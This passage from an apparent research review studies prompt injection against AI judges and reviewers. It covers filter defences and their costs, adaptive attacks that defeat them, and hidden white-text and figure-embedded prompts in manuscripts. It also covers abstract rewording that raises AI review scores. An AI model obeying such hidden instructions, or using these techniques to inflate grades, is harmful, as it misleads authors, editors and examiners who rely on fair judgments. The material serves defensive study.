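| Perplexity check with windows | 21.7% | 40.0% |
| Asking a language model | 27.3% | 66.7% |
| Re-tokenization | 16.8% | 29.7% |
| Delimiters | 61.1% | 93.4% |
| Repeating the instructions after the text | 63.8% | 92.2% |
| Warning the judge | 61.8% | 93.0% |
| Structured format with reserved markers | 59.8% | 84.1% |

Re-tokenization stopped the most attacks but kept only 30% of normal usefulness. Raina and colleagues had warned against defences that alter the text, because a judge may be grading the fluency and style that the alteration damages. Delimiters, repeated instructions and warnings to the judge barely reduced attack success. The structured format cut it by about 6.5 points, though it looks equally ineffective in the table because Li and colleagues compared it with a higher starting rate of 66.3%.

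"Usefulness" has two meanings here. For the perplexity checks and the language-model detector, it is the share of honest translations that the filter accepted. For the other defences, it is how little the defence changed the judge's scores on honest texts. A wrongly blocked translation can go to a human marker, but a distorted score may go unnoticed. The acceptance rates are also rough. They match 13, 12 and 20 acceptances out of 30, so the test may have used very few honest texts.

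Li and colleagues ranked the filters by the average of attack success rate and percentage of usefulness lost. Asking a language model had the lowest score, at 30.3%, but using no defence at all scores 29.9%, which is slightly better. The formula weights the two measures equally. That makes little sense for most operators, because attacks usually affect only a small share of submissions, while lost usefulness affects all the honest ones. These filters become less attractive as attacks get rarer, but they make more sense where one successful attack would do serious harm.

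### What each defence costs to run

Committees and pairwise comparison do not reject honest work outright, but they need more calls to the model. For the 16 summaries of one article in Raina and colleagues' experiment, absolute scoring with one judge takes 16 calls, and comparing every pair in both orders takes 240. With seven judges, the comparisons take 1,680 calls, 105 times as many as scoring with one judge. Each comparison contains two texts, so the seven judges process about 210 times as much submitted text.

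To run fewer comparisons, an operator can compare each text with only a few others. These can be randomly chosen submissions or anchor texts, which have known quality and are compared with every submission.

| Design for 16 texts | One judge | Seven judges |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute scoring | 16 | 112 |
| Absolute scoring after a language-model detector | 32 | 128 |
| Comparison with one anchor, both orders | 32 | 224 |
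| Comparison with four random rivals each, both orders | 64 | 448 |
| Comparison of all pairs, both orders | 240 | 1,680 |

In the designs that use fewer calls, the number of calls grows in proportion to the number of texts instead of its square. Choosing rivals at random makes the ranking noisier. A text that would beat about half of its 15 rivals could easily win one or three of its four comparisons, giving it a win rate of 25% or 75%. Sampling does not make any single comparison harder to manipulate, and drawing weak rivals by chance can add to the effect of an injection.

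Anchors also help show whether an essay meets the standard, which a ranking alone cannot do. If all 16 essays deserve to fail, comparing them with one another still puts one first, without showing that it is below the standard. An anchor on the borderline between pass and fail supplies that standard, provided that the operator keeps it secret.

Filters need much less compute. In RobustJudge, the changes to the prompt needed no extra calls, the basic perplexity check needed two passes by a scoring model, and the language-model detector needed one call per text. If a filter blocks many honest texts, paying people to review what it flags may cost more than running it.

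### Attackers who know the defence

In the filter tests above, the attackers did not adapt to the filters. Li and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and leave attackers who know the filtering rules to future work.

Early research on image classifiers showed that combining weak defences can fail against attacks aimed at the whole combination. *Adversarial Example Defenses* (He, Wei and colleagues, 2017) attacked three combinations by making small changes to images, and all three failed. Two had components designed to work together, and one of these was an ensemble of specialist classifiers, which somewhat resembles a committee. The third combined three unrelated detectors.

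He et al. measured how much they had to change an image to defeat each defence. On handwritten digits, an undefended classifier failed after an average change of 1.38 on their scale. Reducing the image to black and white raised this to 3.86, but smoothing it gave no improvement, at 1.29. A detector that used both methods was not much stronger than the black-and-white reduction alone. Similarly, the three unrelated detectors together were barely harder to fool than the strongest one.

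These attackers had full access to the classifiers, and few essay writers have that kind of access to a judge. But they also had to get past every detector at once, while an attacker facing a committee needs to fool only a majority of its members.

Nasr and colleagues found the same weakness in defences for language models. Their twelve defences included versions of most of the filters above:

- **Delimiters and repeated instructions.** Fixed attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time against one defence of each kind. An adaptive search succeeded more than 95% of the time against both.
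- **Trained detectors.** The search beat three of the four detectors more than 90% of the time and the fourth 71% of the time. It could see each detector's confidence score, which a real attacker often could not.
- **Training the model to ignore injections.** For one such model, the success rate rose from 2% with fixed attacks to 96% with the adaptive search.

Attackers succeeded more often when they knew how the defence worked, but they often succeeded without knowing. One defence runs the model a second time on a harmless task and raises an alarm if the model takes the same actions again. The automated search succeeded 76% of the time without being told how this defence worked, and 95% of the time with full knowledge. On a selected set of scenarios, the search succeeded 69% of the time, while human participants in a public competition collectively succeeded on every scenario.

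In most of these tests, attackers tried to make a model do something forbidden, such as sending data to a stranger. In the test closest to judging, a model had to classify texts either by sentiment or as spam. The attackers made it do the other task instead, with over 80% accuracy, despite a detector designed to notice such a switch. Nasr and colleagues still consider detectors worth having because they block unsophisticated attacks. That could matter a lot in an exam, where many attackers would probably copy a command they had seen.

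One kind of filter has survived a long adaptive test, but it does not work for judges. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) describes an automated attacker that tried to extract secrets from a model over hundreds of rounds. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed, while ordinary program code that checked each reply for the secrets let none through in 15,000 attacks. Such code can't detect an undeserved grade, because a 9 caused by an injection is identical to a deserved one.

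### Collecting a judge's mistakes

An attacker who can try many texts does not always need a clever method, because they can keep whichever text the judge gets wrong. Even if a judge wrongly passes only one bad text in every 1,000, an attacker who submits 1,000 different bad texts has about a 63% chance of getting at least one through. With 10,000 texts, success is almost certain. Both figures assume that the judge's errors are independent.

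*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) documents this effect in judges that decide whether a chatbot's answer is harmful. Safety researchers use such judges to measure attacks on chatbots, and count an attack as successful if the judge flags any of the resulting answers. One attack, Best-of-N, makes random changes to a request up to 10,000 times and keeps the answer that a judge rates most harmful. In one comparison, it had the highest success rate of all the attacks based on the judge's verdicts, but the lowest after the researchers corrected for the judge's false alarms.

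Human labellers reviewed 6,642 answers that a judge had flagged as harmful and found that only 1,437 of them (22%) were. (The paper swaps the percentages for harmful and harmless answers.) The attackers had not set out to fool the judge, but they did so by generating and filtering so many answers.

The evidence is weaker for attacks that use a judge's scores to guide their search. One of the five attacks did this, but neither the judge scores nor the harmfulness that people saw in the answers rose consistently as the attacks progressed. The study shows that trying many texts finds a judge's mistakes, but it does not show that step-by-step optimisation steadily finds more of them.

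Adding judges did not solve the problem. Four other judges were often close to chance in accuracy on a sample with equal numbers of harmful and harmless answers, and the average of their scores did not clearly match the human ratings. On some kinds of request, the judges agreed almost unanimously and were consistently wrong. When three judges were all wrong about an answer, the fourth was usually wrong too, with accuracies such as 17% and 30%, compared with more than 50% overall.

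This loosely resembles an attacker who practises on one judge and then submits to a committee of others, though the answers here contained no injections. The judges also look worse on this sample than they would on ordinary answers, because it includes only answers that another judge had flagged, which left out many of the easy cases.

The researchers recommend collecting several flagged answers before concluding that an attack works. The equivalent for an operator who grades submissions is to limit how many versions an author can submit and to avoid showing the grade after each one, although authors can still practise on other models.

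### Adaptive tests of comparison and committees

Researchers have tested pairwise comparison against attackers who know about it. Raina and colleagues' search for short attack phrases had little success, but JudgeDeceiver and the constant answer that beat GPT-4 won most of their comparisons. Pairwise comparison therefore resembles the filters that looked strong against one attack but failed against a better one.

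No known study reports an attack tuned to a committee's combined verdict. None of the nine attack studies listed in Al Masoud and colleagues' survey targets a committee. The twelve defences that Nasr and colleagues broke include neither committees of judges nor pairwise comparison. Maloyan and Namiot, whose committee results are still the main ones, describe the long-term effectiveness of defences against adaptive attackers as an open question.

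A proper test would let the same attacker search against one judge and then against the committee, with the same number of calls each time. The committee should at least slow the attacker down, because each text takes more calls to try. The test would show whether the committee's advantage disappears when the attacker can make more calls.

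## Cases from contests, peer review and commercial judges

Outside the experiments above, where researchers chose the attacks, contestants and authors with something to gain choose their own. Most known attempts are plain commands, often hidden from human readers. These cases offer little evidence about committees or pairwise comparison, because few involved either. In one contest several judges graded every essay, but the scoring rewarded disagreement among them. The constant answer submitted to AlpacaEval is the only known case that clearly involved pairwise comparison.

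### A contest that rewarded disagreement

The machine-learning competition site Kaggle ran a contest called "LLMs: You Can't Please Them All". Contestants submitted short essays, several judges graded each one, and an entry's success depended on how much the judges disagreed. According to Maloyan and Namiot, who analysed the top solutions, the contest tested whether an author could push one judge's grade well above the consensus of the others.

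The winning entry put long, rare words before a command that mentioned both a very low grade and a high one. Judges that interpreted the command differently could therefore give very different grades. The entry scored 30.010 on the contest's own scale, which is not a success rate. Nearly all the other effective entries also contained an explicit command, and some added odd formatting or a false claim of authority.

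An injection can steer some of the judges without defeating the committee. Suppose three judges would give an essay 4, 5 and 6 out of 10, and an injection makes each judge it steers give a 10.

| Effect of the injection | Grades | Median | Gap between highest and lowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| No injection | 4, 5, 6 | 5 | 2 |
| Steers one judge | 4, 5, 10 | 5 | 6 |
| Steers two judges | 4, 10, 10 | 10 | 6 |
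| Steers all three | 10, 10, 10 | 10 | 0 |

The gap between the judges' scores is the same whether the injection steers one judge or two, but the median resists the injection only when it steers one. An injection that steers all three judges produces no disagreement, so it would do badly in the contest and very well in an exam. The contest showed that authors can steer individual judges and that one text can affect different judges differently, but it did not measure how often an author can steer a majority.

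Because judges react differently to the same injected text, an operator can treat disagreement between them as a sign of injection. A rule that sends an essay to a human reviewer when the judges' scores differ by more than three points would catch the injections in the table that steer one or two judges, but not the one that steers all three. However, Kaggle's contestants were trying to cause disagreement, whereas a student who wants a high grade has reason to avoid it. The rule would therefore probably catch more contest entries than real cheats. It could still catch a student who tested an injection on one model and didn't know how the others would react.

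Maloyan and Namiot based the rare-words attack in their own experiments on the winning entry, but changed the command to an instruction to give a top grade. This attack was the least successful of their four against each of the five single judges, so a text that makes a panel disagree is not necessarily effective at raising grades.

### Hidden instructions in manuscripts

Scientific journals and conferences ask several reviewers to assess each paper, usually by absolute scoring, and some reviewers now have a language model write the review. Baumann, Pei and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation*, examined all 75,800 reviews of the 19,490 papers under review at ICLR 2026, a leading machine-learning conference. A detector of AI-written text had labelled 21% of the reviews as AI-generated. If an author hides an instruction in a paper, there is therefore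 a fair chance that a model will read it.

At least 8,015 of the ICLR papers had both an AI-generated review and a human one. A mixed panel like this is loosely a committee, and it may be better protected against hidden text than a committee of language models, because a human reviewer would not see white text on a white page. For those papers, the average human score predicted the final decision better than the average AI score did, so raising only the AI scores might not have been enough to get a paper accepted.

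The practice of hiding prompts in papers seems to have started with a social media post in November 2024. The Guardian's *Scientists reportedly hiding AI text prompts in academic papers* reports that the Nvidia researcher Jonathan Lorraine suggested adding a prompt to avoid harsh reviews from language models. By July 2025, the news organisation Nikkei had found hidden prompts in 17 papers on the preprint server arXiv, most of them in computer science. Smithsonian magazine reported that the papers' lead authors worked at 14 institutions in eight countries, including Peking University, KAIST in South Korea and Columbia University.

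Lin (2025), in *Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review*, reported 18 manuscripts with hidden prompts. The prompts ranged from a short demand for praise to a detailed outline of the review for the model to write. Similar searches of four other preprint servers and of published, peer-reviewed papers found none.

Cursor's *Hidden AI prompt in academic papers proves effective* reports that one author withdrew the paper, while another called the prompts a defence against "lazy reviewers" who should not be using AI at all. But the prompts were instructions to praise the paper, which benefit the author whether or not anyone catches the reviewer. The defence would be more convincing if they had been instructions to include something harmless but recognisable, such as an unusual phrase, which would expose a reviewer's use of AI without making the review more favourable.

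*AI Manipulation of the Peer Review Process* reports that some of the papers had already been accepted at conferences. Several authors later withdrew their papers. Acceptance does not show that the prompts worked, because the papers might have been accepted anyway and nobody has shown which reviewers used a model.

Tomorrow's Publisher's *Retracted paper exposes how hidden prompts can sway AI peer review* (2026) summarises a simulation of medical peer review, published in *JAMA Network Open*, that tested what such prompts can do when a model does read them. Hidden instructions raised the quality scores given by three AI systems and made them worse at finding scientific flaws. In some conditions, recommendations to accept rose from none to nearly all. Stricter instructions to the models did not reliably prevent this.

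The researchers did not combine the systems' verdicts. But if at least two of the three systems each recommended nearly every attacked paper, a majority vote would also have recommended nearly all of them, because failures that common must overlap.

### The retraction of November 2026

In October 2026 a Taylor & Francis journal, *Computer Methods in Biomechanics and Biomedical Engineering*, published an article that still contained instructions telling an AI reviewer to praise it and mention nothing negative. Jones (2026) reports that Zeynep Arsel, a marketing professor at Concordia University in Montreal, drew attention to it on LinkedIn (*More AI Prompts Found in Journal Papers*). The article's five authors work at Northeast Forestry University in China.

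Times Higher Education reported on 19 November (*AI prompt paper retracted by publisher after investigation*, 2026) that Taylor & Francis had investigated the article and retracted it for breaching its editorial policies. According to Tomorrow's Publisher, the authors confirmed that they had inserted the prompt into a revised manuscript, as white, one-point text in the data-availability statement.

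If the prompt first appeared in the revision, it could not have influenced earlier rounds of review. No report establishes that a model reviewed the revision, so the prompt may have had no effect. Reviewers, editors and production staff all failed to remove the instructions before publication. Arsel blamed reviewers who do not read the papers they are assigned and publishers who leave steps such as copyediting to machines.

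Retraction Watch's *‘Give this paper a good review’* (2026) describes a second find, by Nick Brown, a visiting scholar at Linnaeus University in Sweden, who had searched Google Scholar for common injection phrases. One result was a preprint on SSRN, where Lin's searches had found nothing the year before. Its authors had placed a tiny text box inside a figure, in the same colour as the graph, and used it to request a review that was balanced but favourable in the end. Such a review would look less suspicious than pure praise. The published journal version does not contain the text box.

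Both instructions were practically invisible on the page but present in the file's text. If some judges on a committee had read only images of the pages, as suggested earlier for invisible type, they would have had a good chance of outvoting the judges that read the text. As far as is known, neither case involved such a committee.

### What conferences and publishers did

Conference organisers responded mainly with bans and penalties. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Gaming AI-Assisted Peer Reviews Poses New Risks to the Scientific Community*, describe the rules at three large conferences:

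- **CVPR 2026**, a computer-vision conference, treats hidden prompts as collusion and an ethics violation, and may reject the paper without review.
- **ICLR 2026** also calls them collusion and holds both authors and reviewers accountable.
- **ICML 2026**, a machine-learning conference, can reject an author's other submissions as well, along with those of co-authors.

Guidelines in South Korea also ban hidden prompts, as Retraction Watch's *Weekend reads* (2026) noted in September.

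ICML rejected 497 papers that year in a separate crackdown on reviewers, so that figure is not a count of authors who hid prompts. The organisers used watermarked PDFs to detect language-model use, and flagged about 1% of all reviews as breaking a no-AI policy that the reviewers had agreed to.

The organisers of NeurIPS, another machine-learning conference, put hidden prompts of their own into papers to catch reviewers who relied on AI. According to the news site The Transmitter, the AI researcher Sara Atito noticed the same prompt in all four papers she was reviewing and in the organisers' copy of her own paper. Reviewers who did not know where the prompts came from could have blamed the authors. When reviewers asked about the prompts, the organisers told them not to penalise the papers.

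Such a trap works only if the reviewer's model follows instructions in the paper's text, which is the same weakness an author's injection exploits. An author might therefore also have steered the model of any reviewer the trap catches. Traps and penalties may discourage cheating, but they do not make a model any harder to steer.

### Rewording the abstract

A ban on hidden prompts does not cover an author who rewrites a paper to suit an AI reviewer. *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (2026) describes a move from explicit commands to this subtler manipulation. Li, Zhang and colleagues tested an extreme version in June 2026 by changing only the abstract, which made up about 3.5% of a typical conference paper in their sample.

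Their program had a language model reword the abstract repeatedly and kept the versions that a reviewer model rated highest. In most settings it tried 20 versions per paper, which took about five minutes and cost about $1. *No Hidden Prompts Needed!* (2026) notes that Kaneko's earlier method of this kind needed more than two thousand model calls per paper.

The researchers compared three ways of rewording: preserving the exact meaning, writing a new abstract from a summary of the paper, and exaggerating the paper's contribution. The main test used 80 rejected conference papers, half written by people and half by AI. The reviewer model, either Gemini 3 Flash or GPT 5.4 Mini, rated each paper out of 10 eight times before the rewording and eight times after. An attack counted as successful if the average rating rose and the rise was statistically significant at the 5% level.

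The attack succeeded on about 38% of papers when the best of the three strategies was counted for each. Successful attacks gained an average of 1.31 points with Gemini and 0.88 with GPT. If the other papers gained nothing on average, the gain across all papers would be about 0.5 points with Gemini and 0.3 with GPT. Baumann and colleagues got a similar result by having a model rewrite 60 whole papers in a single pass, at about $0.25 each. Their average gain across GPT and Claude reviewers was 0.45 points, counting both successes and failures.

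Chance cannot explain a 38% success rate. If rewording had no effect, each strategy would pass the test on up to 5% of papers, and at least one of three independent strategies would pass on up to about 14%. Li, Zhang and colleagues also report that more than 60% of papers improved by some amount. This is much weaker evidence because ratings vary between runs, so a rewording with no real effect would often raise the average in at least one of three attempts.

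The attack did less well on 20 published papers from the journal *Nature Communications*. Writing a new abstract succeeded on 20% of them with Gemini and 5% with GPT. The GPT result is a single paper, about what the test would produce by chance. Li, Zhang and colleagues suggest that the attack was weaker because these papers are about twice as long, so the abstract is a smaller part of what the model reads.

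Some of the gain could reflect better writing, since the most successful strategy tells the model to make the abstract clearer and more precise. But the ratings for soundness and contribution rose more than those for presentation. Soundness covers the methods and whether the evidence supports the claims, and a new abstract changes neither the methods nor the evidence. Scores were also easier to raise for papers that the AI reviewer had firmly rejected than for borderline ones. The success rate was more than 50% for the rejected papers and less than 30% for the borderline ones. An editor who used such a reviewer to screen out weak submissions would rely on it where it was easiest to manipulate.

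A filter would have almost nothing to detect, because the abstracts contain no command and two of the three strategies barely changed their perplexity. The third, writing a new abstract from a summary, raised perplexity slightly, but probably not enough to stand out from ordinary scientific prose. Baumann and colleagues point out that even a complete rewrite need not break any current rule, since conferences generally allow authors to use AI to improve their writing.

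Neither study used a committee or pairwise comparison. Li, Zhang and colleagues tested whether abstracts tuned on one model also worked on another. The abstracts succeeded less often on the new model, but when they did, the gain was about as large as usual for that model. Swaying two companies' models separately is easier than swaying both with one text, so a mixed committee might reduce the success rate. The researchers expect an abstract tuned on several models at once to transfer better, but they did not test this. Tests of assertive style by Tripathi and colleagues suggest that pairwise comparison could make matters worse, and the style edits by Yang and colleagues succeeded both with and without it.

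Asking the same model for several reviews would not help much, because each successful attack had already clearly raised the ratings across eight such reviews. Under two of the strategies, the eight ratings also agreed more closely after a successful attack than before it, so an operator who treated disagreement as a warning sign would have trusted the manipulated papers more than the originals.

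Agents4Science 2025, a conference for papers written by AI, used a committee of three language models to review each submission, and human experts then examined the ones that scored above 4.0. Half of the 80 rejected papers in the rewording experiment came from this conference, but the researchers judged them with one model at a time. Repeating the experiment with the conference's three reviewers would show whether rewording could have got rejected papers past the committee to the human experts.

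### A commercial judge and a court

Li, Xu and colleagues used RobustJudge, the test system described earlier, to test PAI-Judge, a judge that Alibaba offers through its cloud platform. PAI-Judge resisted the standard attacks but not the optimised ones, so a customer who tried a few well-known injections before buying would have overestimated its resistance. It is unknown whether adding judges from other companies would have stopped the optimised attacks.

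Hidden prompts have also led to penalties outside science. In 2026 a court in Connecticut imposed sanctions over them. The sanctions show that the court considered the conduct improper, but they don't show whether any model obeyed the prompts.

### Attempts that nobody counts

These cases prove that people try to manipulate judges, but the number of discoveries is a poor guide to the number of attempts. Searches for hidden prompts mostly look for familiar English phrases, so they miss authors who wrote their own prompt instead of copying a well-known one. The journal version of the preprint that Brown found had no hidden prompt, so a search of published articles alone would have missed the case. Searches also can't detect manipulation by rewording an abstract, because there is no hidden prompt to find.

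Agreement between separate searches is not much reassurance either. Biologists estimate the size of an animal population by catching it twice. If they catch n₁ animals the first time and n₂ the second, and m animals appear in both catches, the population is roughly

N = n₁ · n₂ / m

If all 17 of Nikkei's papers were among Lin's 18, the estimated total would be 17 × 18 / 17 = 18, which implies that the two searches together missed nothing. But the formula assumes that the searches are independent, and two searches for the same phrases on the same server will tend to find and miss the same papers. The second search therefore adds little information, as does a second committee member who makes the same mistakes as the first.

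Conference organisers could check for hidden text more thoroughly, because they hold the file of every submission, including rejected ones. They could compare the text in each file with what is visible on the page, which would reveal concealed instructions whatever their wording. They could then run the same AI reviewer on each affected paper with and without the hidden text, and compare the scores to see which instructions would have worked.
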